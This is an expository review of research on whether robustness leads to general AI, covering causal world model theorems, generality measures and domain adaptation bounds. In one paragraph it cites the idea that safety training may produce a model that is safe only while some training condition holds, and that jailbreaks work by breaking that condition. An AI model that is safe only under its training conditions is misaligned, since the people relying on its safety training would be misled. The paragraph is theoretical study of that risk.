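An input x is reachable if some setting θ′ in Θ keeps the expected loss on it within a tolerance ε. The ceiling is the set of reachable inputs when Θ contains every setting that developers could practically adjust the present model to. According to Wang and colleagues, two kinds of input lie beyond the ceiling. One depends on information that is in neither the model nor the data available for adjusting it, such as yesterday's news or a private document. The other needs more exact computation than any feasible setting can perform, such as multiplying very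 long numbers.

The paper's abstract claims a proof, but the main text offers an "argument sketch" and states that a rigorous version would need precise definitions of its terms. This imprecision matters for the arithmetic argument, because the definition allows a different adjustment for each input, and developers could train a model to answer any one multiplication correctly. It may be impossible to get all of them right with the same weights, but that is a different claim. The argument about missing information is sound, but it has little to do with intelligence, since even a very clever person can't know yesterday's news without hearing it from somewhere.

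Wang and colleagues then add a set T of outside resources, such as documents, tools and people to consult. The combined system can reach

R_ag = R_ε(Θ) ∪ R_ext(T)

where R_ext(T) contains the inputs that some sequence of calls to those resources can handle. This union can't be smaller than R_ε(Θ), and it is larger whenever the resources supply something the model lacks. Wang and colleagues call the proposition "tautological by design" and say that its content lies in the choice of resources. It doesn't tell us how well a real system would do. An input counts as reachable if a suitable sequence of calls exists, even if the system would never find it. Nor does the union record any losses, as when a system knows the right answer, looks it up anyway, and changes its mind because of a bad document.

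An agentic system, as the paper defines it, must diagnose how an input is new, choose between at least two responses (one that adjusts the model and one that doesn't), be able to use something outside the model, and check its output and try again if the check fails. Adding a search engine to a model is not enough to meet this definition. The paper acknowledges that many well-known systems don't meet all of these conditions, so its evidence comes from partial examples.

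They discuss seven objections, and accept one fully and another in part. They partly accept that outside resources introduce new failures: searches return the wrong documents, tools make mistakes, and errors accumulate over many steps. They reply that people can at least inspect a document or a tool's output, whereas a fluent false answer from a model gives them nothing to inspect. They fully accept that agentic systems cannot do everything that model-centred methods can, and withdraw their earlier claim that they could. For example, training on diverse environments shapes a model in ways that no action during use can reproduce.

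The weak point is diagnosis, because the system has to recognise unfamiliar cases correctly to choose the right tool. If it mistakes a question about a new drug for one about an old drug, it may never start a search. The original problem therefore comes back in the part of the system that decides what to do. Wang and colleagues list this kind of diagnosis as an unsolved problem.

Supporters of the broader thesis can also reply that general AI need not be a single network. If a model, its tools and its checks can together handle whatever they encounter, the whole system is general. This reply is weaker if engineers designed the *harness*, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act, for one type of problem, because success on that type is weak evidence that the system can handle another.

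### Is generality a different property?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers stop trying to measure the intelligence of AI models and measure their generality instead. They reject the assumptions that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence and that a single hidden trait explains success. Their definition starts from a distribution Q over tasks. If f_M(t) is the performance of model M on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the model's generality is its expected performance:

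E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[ f_M(t) ]

A footnote distinguishes this measure of generality from "generalization" in learning theory. Under this measure, a model trained on every task in Q and a model trained on none of them are equally general if they perform equally well, so a company could raise a model's generality just by training it on more of the tasks. Robustness on one task barely affects the measure. If Q contains 1,000 equally likely tasks, and better training raises the accuracy of tumour classification across hospitals from 0.7 to 1, generality rises by 0.0003.

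An average hides which tasks a model fails, so Dhar and colleagues add a second measure. They arrange tasks by difficulty h and write ψ_M(h) for the model's average success at each level. The spread S_M is given by

S_M² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ_M(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by success. They take 1/S_M as a direct measure of generality, on the grounds that a general model succeeds consistently on easier tasks and then declines cleanly, while a specialist's successes are scattered.

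Expected performance and 1/S_M can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1, another solves every task up to difficulty 2, and both fail at everything harder. Then 1/S_M is about 3.5 for the weaker model and 1.2 for the stronger one. If difficulties from 0 to 2 are equally common, their expected performance is 0.5 and 1. Comparing models by 1/S_M therefore makes sense only when they are of similar strength.

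Dhar and colleagues argue that narrow systems are often brittle and that, where tasks keep changing, generality is "a precondition for robustness". If they are right, robustness may be a sign of generality without being a way to achieve it.

Another version of the argument treats transfer as one requirement among several. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Yarrow, 2025) lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. A system might recognise a cartoon banana after training only on photographs and still be unable to plan a long project. Yarrow also distinguishes generalisation from breadth, citing DeepMind's MuZero, which learned 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th without further training. The post goes too far in saying that language models have made no progress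 on any of the six. One commenter objected that OpenAI's o3 had reached human-level performance on the first ARC test, where each puzzle gives only a few examples.

However, the items on Yarrow's list may not be independent. Forethought suspects that weak generalisation and weak data efficiency are linked, since both show up as poor performance where data is scarce. Continual learning is related too, because a system that keeps learning can adapt to a new environment even if it does badly there at first. Progress on one problem could therefore bring progress on others.

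Forethought also distinguishes between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm to master both. This supports the idea that robustness is a step toward more general AI, but only if "robustness" refers to the algorithm. A tumour classifier may work in every hospital because its developers used an excellent learning algorithm, or because they used an ordinary one and collected scans from everywhere, and we can't tell which from its accuracy alone.

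### What each side predicts

Both sides expect models to improve at the tasks that companies train them for, so those improvements don't favour either side. They disagree about how much data each new skill will need. If varied training produces general concept use, each additional skill should need less data than the one before, and eventually a few examples should be enough. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), whose company Mechanize builds training environments, estimate that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 trained on mathematics problems that would take a person about six years of continuous work. They expect models to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks after training on roughly 10,000 years' worth of work across thousands of environments, although they admit that skills from current reinforcement learning transfer poorly. If robustness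 is only an engineering goal, companies will keep paying for data for each new skill, and performance will keep falling sharply on tasks the data doesn't cover.

New kinds of test should also help distinguish the two views. If robustness is a step toward more general AI, models that are reliable in unfamiliar environments should do well on their first attempt at puzzles, games and combinations of concepts that nobody prepared them for. If it is only an engineering goal, they should do poorly at first, then improve quickly once developers collect similar examples or build a suitable harness. A high score means little unless we know what the model had seen before and what software surrounded it.

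The most direct test is still the controlled comparison of two wildlife classifiers. If Dhar and colleagues are right that generality leads to robustness, rather than the reverse, the more robust classifier should learn new tasks no faster than the other, but training on more kinds of task should make models more robust.

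## Must a system that adapts to every change have learned a causal model?

An experiment could show whether robustness and quick learning go together in practice. Theorists have tried to settle part of the question by proving what a system must have learned if it can adapt to every change in its surroundings. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people often take to mean that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, object that Conant and Ashby proved something weaker, which a trivial controller could satisfy.

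Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, proved a more precise version. Roughly, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. An agent here is anything that chooses between options to achieve something, so a classifier counts, and its decision is the label it assigns.

### Interventions, local shifts and regret

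In one of the paper's examples, a doctor decides whether to give patients a painkiller. Each patient may have disease X, disease Y, both or neither, and the doctor can't see which. The causal graph has an arrow from X to Y if having X changes a patient's chance of Y.

If a hospital cures everyone of X, it intervenes on X, written do(X = 0). The result can differ from what we see in patients who never had X, because those patients may differ from the others in other ways.

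A *local* intervention replaces a variable's value with something that depends only on that value. For a disease that a patient either has or lacks, there are four local interventions: leave it alone, cure everyone, infect everyone, or swap the sick and the healthy. Giving Y only to patients with X is not local. Richens and Everitt exclude such changes because making Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already causes X, so allowing it would assume part of the graph that the proof is meant to recover. They allow mixtures, in which each patient receives one local intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

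A policy is a rule for making decisions based on observations. An agent's *regret*, written δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If the best policy on a ward yields an average benefit of 3 points and the doctor achieves 2.8, the doctor's regret is 0.2.

The proof requires two assumptions about the task. First, the decision does not alter the variables that determine the utility, so the painkiller can relieve symptoms but cannot cure X or Y. Second, no single policy is best for every possible mix of patients, because otherwise the doctor could ignore the ward.

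### The three theorems

Theorem 1 is about a perfect agent. Suppose an observer knows the variables, the utility function, and the agent's optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments that meet the two assumptions, this information determines the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. "Almost all" means that drawing an environment's probabilities and utilities at random from a smooth distribution would produce an exception with probability zero.

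Theorem 2 covers agents that make mistakes. If the agent's regret is at most δ under each of these shifts, the observer can recover an approximate model. Its probabilities are wrong by at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly for small δ. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may lack arrows for weak causal links.

Theorem 3 is the converse, that anyone with the exact causal model can work out the optimal policy under any intervention on it, for any utility function defined on the same variables. Researchers already knew this for exact models. If the model's probabilities are off by a small amount ε, the regret grows linearly in ε.

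An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition. To control the utility despite every disturbance, an agent has to account for whatever influences the utility directly, then whatever influences those things, and so on.

### Reading a probability off a decision

The appendix to the paper works through the simplest case, with two hidden yes-or-no variables and one yes-or-no decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the painkiller's net benefit is +4 for a patient with both diseases, +2 for a patient with exactly one, and −2 for a patient with neither. Withholding it is always worth 0. The observer knows these values but not how common the diseases are.

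The observer first asks what the doctor would do on a ward where the hospital has cured everyone of X. If a share p of these patients have Y, the painkiller is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 on average. The doctor withholds it, so the observer learns only that p is at most one half.

To find the number, the observer mixes this ward with one where the right decision is obvious and different, namely a ward where everyone has both diseases. Each patient comes under the first intervention with probability q and under the second with probability 1 − q, so the painkiller is worth

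q(4p − 2) + 4(1 − q)

The doctor gives the painkiller when q is 0 and withholds it when q is 1. As q rises, a perfect doctor's decision flips exactly where this expression is zero. If it flips at q = 0.8, then 4p − 2 must be −1, so the observer can infer from the painkiller decision that p, the frequency of the hidden disease, is 0.25.

In general, let Δ₁ be the difference in value between the two decisions under the intervention of interest, and Δ₀ the same difference under the comparison intervention. The flip comes at

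q_crit = 1 / (1 − Δ₁/Δ₀)

Here Δ₁ is −1 and Δ₀ is 4, which gives 0.8 again.

The observer then repeats the procedure with a ward where everyone has X, mixed with one where nobody has either disease. If the flip comes at q = 0.4, half of the patients with X have Y. Infecting people with X therefore raises the rate of Y from 25% to 50%, so the graph has an arrow from X to Y. If the hospital then fixes Y instead, and two more mixtures both show that 40% of patients have X, Y doesn't influence X. The observer can then fill in the whole table: 20% of untreated patients have both diseases, 20% only X, 15% only Y and 45% neither.

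The example also shows how an exception to the theorem can arise. If the painkiller were worth exactly +4 to everyone with X, whether or not they also had Y, Y would make no difference on a ward full of X patients, and no mixture would reveal how many of them had Y.

A doctor with some regret may flip too early or too late. If the regret is at most 0.2, a flip observed at 0.8 implies only that between 19% and 31% of patients have Y once X is cured, and a flip observed at 0.4 implies that between 25% and 75% have Y when everyone has X. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't be sure there is an arrow. If the regret is at most 0.1, the ranges shrink to 22–28% and 37.5–62.5%, which don't overlap, so the observer can be sure there is one. Halving the regret halved the width of each range, as we would expect from Theorem 2.

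Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments of this kind, with the arrow between X and Y pointing in a random direction. They measured regret as a fraction of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. Even when the agent's regret could be as high as 30% of that difference, the procedure found the correct graph in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. Richens and Everitt calculated the best decision for the agent and let it choose at random whenever the worse one stayed within the permitted regret, rather than training a network. The test therefore shows that an observer can extract a causal graph from imperfect decisions, but not that machine learning produces agents that decide this well.

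### Changing the goal instead of the environment

The doctor has one goal and faces many altered wards. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead studied an agent that has to pursue many goals in a fixed environment. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that "world model" is still a loosely defined term. Richens and colleagues use it for an approximation to the environment's transition probabilities, where P_ss′(a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

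They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the current state in full and never acts at random. A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several simple goals in order, and the number of them in the sequence is the overall goal's depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

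An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. The theorem states that such an agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of depth 11, 0.07 for depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. In principle, even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

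The extraction again depends on finding where a choice flips. Suppose a robot can open a sticky door 70% of the time by pushing it. An observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives: in ten pushes, the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. When r is 6, the second alternative is more likely, at 65%. When r is 7, the first is more likely, at 62%. A perfect robot therefore switches from the second alternative to the first when r reaches 7, which puts the door's probability of opening near 0.7. Longer series of pushes would locate that probability more precisely.

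A second theorem shows that short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent only has to pick the action most likely to produce a given result at the next step, even a perfect policy is not enough to determine the probabilities. For example, an agent choosing the better of two doors only needs to know which opens more often.

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and at every depth the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The average error of the recovered model still fell in proportion to about 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents had learned to handle. This is encouraging, since real agents also do well at some goals and badly at others, but a 20-state environment is tiny.

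Together with the earlier result, the theorem implies that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in one environment. Suppose a hospital records both diseases every day. A doctor who can predict tomorrow's record from today's record and the treatment has enough information to plan for any goal, without knowing whether X and Y influence each other within the same day. The doctor would need to know this to adapt to a ward where someone has altered X. A fully robust system would therefore also have the knowledge needed to pursue new goals. This supports the view that robustness leads toward generality, but it fits equally well with the rival view of Dhar and colleagues that generality is a precondition for robustness.

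### Random policies and hidden states

Many trained agents act partly at random, and few see everything that matters. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions. For an agent that may act at random and has a failure rate δ below one half on goals of depth 2n + 1, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

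For the sticky door, with a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, this comes to 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an agent that never acts at random. The limit is one half because an agent could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin. It would succeed half the time, which is at least half of the best achievable chance, but we would learn nothing from its choices.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only partial or unreliable signs of the true state. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive, because it covers a world in which every state looks identical. The bound holds even there because the goals still refer to true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. Delay also carries no penalty, so after its first choice the agent can wander at random until it has tried the action often enough. It only needs to know which alternative is more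 likely. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in that world of identical states would not need to know anything about the transitions. The extension therefore gives little reason to expect a world model in an agent trained and rewarded based on observations.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals for agents that don't act at random. An observer can ask the robot to choose between opening the sticky door r times in a row and failing to open it once. Three successes in a row have a probability of 34% and a single failure 30%, so a perfect robot prefers the three successes. It prefers the failure to four successes, which have a probability of only 24%. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the probability of opening the door is between 68% and 72%. With such two-option goals, the error shrinks as log n / n, faster than 1/√n, so the agent has to be good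 at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

### Does containing a model mean using one?

The theorems support two premises in the case for robustness as a route to general AI. One is that a rule that works under every change must capture the concept itself. Theorems 1 and 2 make this precise by showing that a system that adapts to every change in a specified set must have information equivalent to a causal model. A rule based on yellow ear tags would fail, because one of the changes removes the tags.

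The other is that a system can reuse such a concept for new tasks. By Theorem 3, a causal model of the two diseases is enough to choose well for any other objective that depends on them, such as whom to isolate if Y is contagious. Richens and Everitt speculate that this could explain how broad abilities emerge. An agent trained in many environments has an incentive to learn a causal model, which it could then use for tasks it was not trained on.

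But the proofs concern what information an agent contains, and it may contain information it can't use. Imagine a very long table that lists the best decision for every ward. An observer could recover the causal graph from it, so by the standard of the theorems it contains a causal model. Nothing in the table uses the graph, though, and the table wouldn't help decide whom to isolate unless someone first extracted the graph. Richens and colleagues accept the general point and note that they prove that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

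How the agent got its policy also matters. A doctor could try both decisions on each new ward and keep the better one. Those decisions would reveal the whole graph, even though the doctor started with no causal knowledge and learned from the new wards themselves. Richens and Everitt's conclusion about what an agent must already know applies to agents that adapt without further training, which is the demanding kind of transfer. The painkiller table would qualify as this kind of transfer only if someone had compiled it beforehand.

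There is some evidence that networks form usable models. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment in which a small language model, trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. An agent might also write the rules of an unfamiliar game as an explicit program and use it to plan. The theorems apply regardless of the agent's internal structure, so they don't imply either possibility.

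### Can training produce such an agent?

If good decisions under every shift require a causal model, a learner needs enough data and assumptions to identify one. Richens and Everitt describe this as a hidden problem of causal discovery. As with storks and birth rates, data from one hospital usually fit a causal arrow in either direction, so without further assumptions no method can guarantee good decisions after every shift. Unlabelled data from the changed wards can help in principle. If changing one variable alters how often the other occurs, the arrow must run from the first to the second.

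The theorems describe what a fully robust agent would have to contain, but not how to build one. Rewarding robustness creates an incentive to learn a causal model, but Richens and Everitt say the incentive is not enough if the data don't identify the model. They also accept that other preferences built into a learning method may produce good enough decisions in many practical settings without causal knowledge. A wildlife classifier that has to work at a few hundred similar camera sites may be such a case.

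### Do real systems meet the assumptions?

The original theorems exclude most robots, because a robot's actions change the environment that determines its success. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proving that agents that can adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model in this case too. One of their examples is an industrial robot that moves about a plant and transforms products.

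The original theorems also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt reply that unknown shifts are harder, so whatever an agent needs to know for known shifts it also needs for unknown ones. That is correct, but if the shifts are unknown, there may be no agents to which the theorem applies. A doctor who gets no information about the ward must treat all wards alike. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret is to give the painkiller to two thirds of patients at random. Its regret is 4/3 both where everyone has both diseases and where nobody has either, and a regret that large would make the recovered probabilities useless.

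Real agents usually have to infer a change from clues. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) covers agents that see only their own history, so any information they have about the world must be in their memory. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent can plan in an unknown environment by tracking how likely each combination of state and environment is. Both settings are closer to real use than one where the agent receives an exact description of every environment.

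The size of the set of shifts is a more serious obstacle. With ten yes-or-no variables there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of local interventions, and the agent must do well on every mixture of them. Richens and Everitt note that such mixtures can produce any probability distribution over the variables. The set still leaves out some common changes, such as a disease that nobody had considered, or a hospital that starts admitting only the sickest patients. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, which is plausible, but their theorems don't specify which part.

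Skill that varies from goal to goal causes a similar difficulty for the world-model theorem. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that for a suboptimal agent that chooses its actions only from the current state and the goal, no failure rate below 100% holds for all goals of every depth. The original theorem can still apply to such an agent up to some fixed depth. They propose certifying an agent one transition at a time, concentrating on the steps that success depends on, such as logging in to a website. For each certified step, they prove an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a term that depends on the failure rate. But their procedure needs the true transition probability as an input, so it can only certify an agent in an environment that people already understand.

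The theorems in Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) come closest to what developers can measure. They use average regret over a specified family of tests instead of the worst case, and they allow agents that act at random. This adds an error proportional to the average regret, and longer goals don't remove that error. For agents that can't see the full state, Nayebi proves that memory must separate histories that lead to clearly different predictions on the tests, but he doesn't claim to recover the transition probabilities. He also shows that an agent can match the effects of every action perfectly without settling counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment.

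Nayebi's main conclusion is that an agent must contain the structure its tests require, but no theorem of this kind can show that it must represent distinctions the tests don't involve. A wildlife classifier tested at new camera sites might have to separate the animal from the background, but it would not have to represent whether cows can climb stairs. The classifier of Beery and colleagues did much worse at new sites and had not learned even to separate animal from background. Language-model agents face far more varied tests, but nobody has shown that one has low regret across every intervention on a realistic environment. For most such environments, nobody can calculate the optimal policy from which to measure regret.

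## Can any learner be guaranteed to work in an unseen environment?

Richens and Everitt proved what an agent must know if it can adapt to every change, but they assumed that such an agent exists. Developers instead start with some pictures and a learning method, and want to know whether the resulting classifier will work in a country where none of the pictures were taken. Without further assumptions, nobody can guarantee that it will, whatever the method and however much data it has.

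### Many rules fit the same examples

Theorists call this result "no free lunch", and its simplest version can be shown just by counting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a learner looking for a rule that sends each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. The learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess where 0 goes. Each of the 16 unseen inputs could go to any of 19 numbers, so 19¹⁶ rules (about 288 quintillion) fit the examples. Exactly one in 19 of these rules sends 0 to 0, which is what most people would guess, and every other answer has the same share.

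One rival to the obvious rule f(x) = x is

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

where only the remainder after division by 19 counts. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11 and nowhere else, so the two rules agree on all the training examples and disagree on every other input. The rival sends 0 to 9.

Textbooks advise choosing from a small family of rules, because a good fit is then less likely to be luck. But the theory gives no reason to prefer one small family to another. Here the straight lines ax + b form a family of 361 rules, and so do the rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which include the rival. Past experience can't provide a reason to prefer one family either, because deciding which kinds of rule will work next, given those that worked before, is another learning problem, and the same counting applies to it.

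The result gives equal weight to every conceivable rule, and most of those look like noise. It therefore shows only that successful learners have a bias they didn't get from data, not that learning fails in our world.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a similar puzzle in 1946. In the version given in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026), "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are grue" as much as "emeralds are green". Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out as needlessly complicated, because how complicated a word is depends on one's language. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date, then green), "green" would be the complicated word, meaning grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter.

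The same thing can happen to a classifier. Suppose the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph of a cat or dog. A rule that always names the right animal is perfect in training, but so is a rule that names the right animal when the pixel is red and the wrong one when it is yellow. The second rule fails on every picture with a yellow pixel. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a version of this problem for AI safety. If some condition holds throughout training, then safety training is equally consistent with a model that is always safe and one that is safe while the condition holds but dangerous otherwise. They suggest that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, work by breaking a condition of this kind.

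### A bound on the error in a new environment

A guarantee therefore has to assume some relation between the old environment and the new one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result. For any classifier h from a family of rules H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

plus a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow. Here ε_S(h) is the classifier's error rate in the old (source) environment and ε_T(h) is its error rate in the new (target) one. To find ½d, take two rules from H and compare how often they disagree in each environment; ½d is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the error of the best shared rule, meaning the lowest total of source and target error that any single rule in H achieves. With a source error of 3%, a distance term of 5% and a λ of 4%, the classifier will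 be wrong at most 12% of the time in the new environment, which is a useful promise.

The bound is less useful for the cows and camels. Suppose H contains only the background rule and the shape rule, with independent errors. In the pooled pictures from the first two countries, the background rule is wrong 15% of the time and the shape rule 18%. In the third country, their error rates are 90% and 18%. The two rules disagree on 27.6% of the old pictures and 75.6% of the new ones, so ½d is the difference, 48%. The shape rule is the best shared rule, so λ is 18% + 18% = 36%. The bound for the background rule is then 15% + 48% + 36% = 99%, close to its true error of 90%. The shape rule's true error is only 18%, but its bound is 102%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

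The distance depends on the whole family of rules, so the shape rule incurs a penalty for a change of landscape that doesn't affect it. Aaronson and colleagues point out that the distance can reach its maximum even if only one pixel changes colour.

Developers may also be unable to calculate the bound. They can estimate the distance without labels by training a second classifier to tell old pictures from new ones, but λ depends on the correct labels in the new environment. In domain generalisation, they can't estimate the distance either, because they don't have even unlabelled pictures from the new environment.

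A better algorithm can't remove these terms. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) considered learners that have labelled data from the old environment and unlabelled data from the new one. They proved that even when the rule connecting inputs to answers stays the same (covariate shift), neither a small distance nor a good shared rule is enough on its own to guarantee success.

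In a variant of their example, 1,000 points lie along a line, alternating between the new environment and the old one, starting with the new. All the old points are camels and all the new ones are cows. The available rules call everything below some cut-off a cow and everything above it a camel. Any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of the old points as of the new ones, so ½d is only 0.2%. No point belongs to both environments, so the labelling rule has not changed anywhere. Yet every cut-off that is perfect on the old points gets at least 499 of the 500 new ones wrong. The bound still holds because λ is 99.8%, but no one could tell that from the unlabelled data.

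A common remedy is reweighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new ones. The same paper shows that two problems can look identical in training, yet reweighting greatly helps in one and does serious harm in the other.

### Treating environments as a sample

Developers who have data from several environments can make a different assumption, that environments are themselves random draws from a larger pool. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, use it to bound the average loss over the pool for a classifier trained on n environments with m examples each. The bound is the training loss plus terms for the flexibility of the rules and the luck of the draw. One of the luck terms is

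3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. The number of examples per environment, m, does not appear in this term, so collecting more scans from the same hospitals doesn't reduce it. With four hospitals and 90% confidence it comes to about 2.04, although the loss can never exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,660 hospitals. A classifier may do well after training on far fewer, but this theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

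Li and colleagues also show that ordinary training approaches the best rule in its family at a rate of 1/√(mn) + 1/√n. They argue that anyone claiming a better general-purpose method should prove either that it converges faster or that its rules extrapolate to new environments. They expect a proof of extrapolation to need assumptions about how the data arise, such as a particular causal structure, which would limit where the method applies.

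The assumption of a common pool also needs justification. Data from past hospitals can't establish that the next one comes from the same pool, for the reason Ebtekar and colleagues give about past learning problems. Even if the next hospital does come from that pool, a learner that performs well on average across the pool can still fail there.

### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues restrict the rules instead. They call a rule *k-sparse* if it depends on at most k of the n features in the input. "Emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses one feature, the kind of stone. The grue version also uses the date, so a learner that considers only 1-sparse rules will never choose it.

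For their main theorem, suppose that the true rule f and the learned rule h are both k-sparse, and let A be the set of features that either of them uses. The learner needs

m ≥ C · (D + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

training examples, where C is a constant and D measures how flexible the rules are once the k features have been chosen. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule that fits all the examples has an error of at most ε in every environment where the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training. All the other features may change in any way. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which features matter, and the price of searching for them is modest: going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the k log n term.

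The set A has to include the features that h uses, because of cases like the red pixel. If the learner may use two features, one of the rules that fit reverses its answer when the pixel turns yellow, so it fails when that happens.

Sparsity doesn't solve the problem of the grass. Suppose the features are "shape" and "background", and every cow in training stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on shape and a rule based on background each use one feature and fit the training data perfectly, so the learner has no reason to choose shape. In a country with cows on beaches, the theorem covers the shape rule but not the background rule, because shape and background now occur in different combinations. This is correct, but only someone who already knows the true rule could tell which rule is covered.

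Goodman's objection also applies to the choice of features, since a camera records pixels, not shapes. Aaronson and colleagues partly answer it by extending the theorem to rules that depend on a few directions in the space of inputs, whatever axes describe that space. For the broad class of such rules that they analyse, the number of examples the learner needs grows in proportion to n instead of log n.

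They also tried sparsity on US census data, training a model on Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000 and testing it on Texans. With nearly all of the 711 columns in use, the model's accuracy was 87.6% on new Californians and 77.3% on Texans. With about 100 columns, it was 87.5% and 86.8%. But developers would not normally use every column. If they had chosen the model that did best on new Californians, they would have used about 450 columns and scored 86.2% in Texas, only 0.6 percentage points below the sparser model.

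### A preference for accessible explanations

Ebtekar and colleagues place no limit on the rules. They start from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that combines the predictions of all possible computer programs. Each additional bit of length halves a program's initial weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, and programs that predict badly lose influence as data arrive. Prediction loss is also measured in bits, and a predictor loses one bit when it gives the right answer a probability of one half. Over a sequence of any length, the combined prediction loses at most 20 bits more in total than a program that takes 20 bits to specify.

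The length of a program depends on the programming language, however, and in some languages "grue" is short. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore replace simplicity with *accessibility*. Programs may look up anything the learner already has access to, such as its own files and the web, and what counts is how much has to be added to that. They call this existing information the vantage point, q. Their main theorem states that, up to a small constant,

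L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x)

The left side is the extra loss of the idealised method, M^q, compared with a rival predictor p on the data x. The right side is the information about x that p's code contains and q does not. A rival can do much better than M^q only if it has some of the answers built in, and a second theorem shows that no short program can reliably generate such information. In the number puzzle, a learner can select f(x) = x after one example. It could select the rival rule before seeing all three examples only if someone had written the equivalent of those examples into the program.

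This is an answer to no free lunch, but it guarantees only that no method available to us would have done much better, not that the method will work in a new country. It also assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every prediction, which a wildlife classifier usually doesn't. The bound limits only the total loss, so M^q could get the first few beach pictures badly wrong and still satisfy it.

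The theorem applies to probabilistic predictions and fails if the loss is the number of mistakes. An adversary can construct a sequence on which M^q gets every bit wrong, even though either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 must be right at least half the time. M^q also can't be run on any computer. Ebtekar and colleagues cite early evidence that neural networks favour short programs, but they present M^q as a standard to compare real systems with.

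### When the data can expose a spurious feature

A learner that has data from several environments can look for features whose relation to the answer stays the same in all of them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask when this search can succeed. In their model, k of the d directions carry the stable information, and the rest are spurious. The diversity of the environments, γ, is how much the behaviour of the spurious features varies from one environment to another.

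If the spurious features relate to the answer in exactly the same way in every training environment, no amount of data identifies the stable ones. When the environments do differ, and differ in enough directions, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

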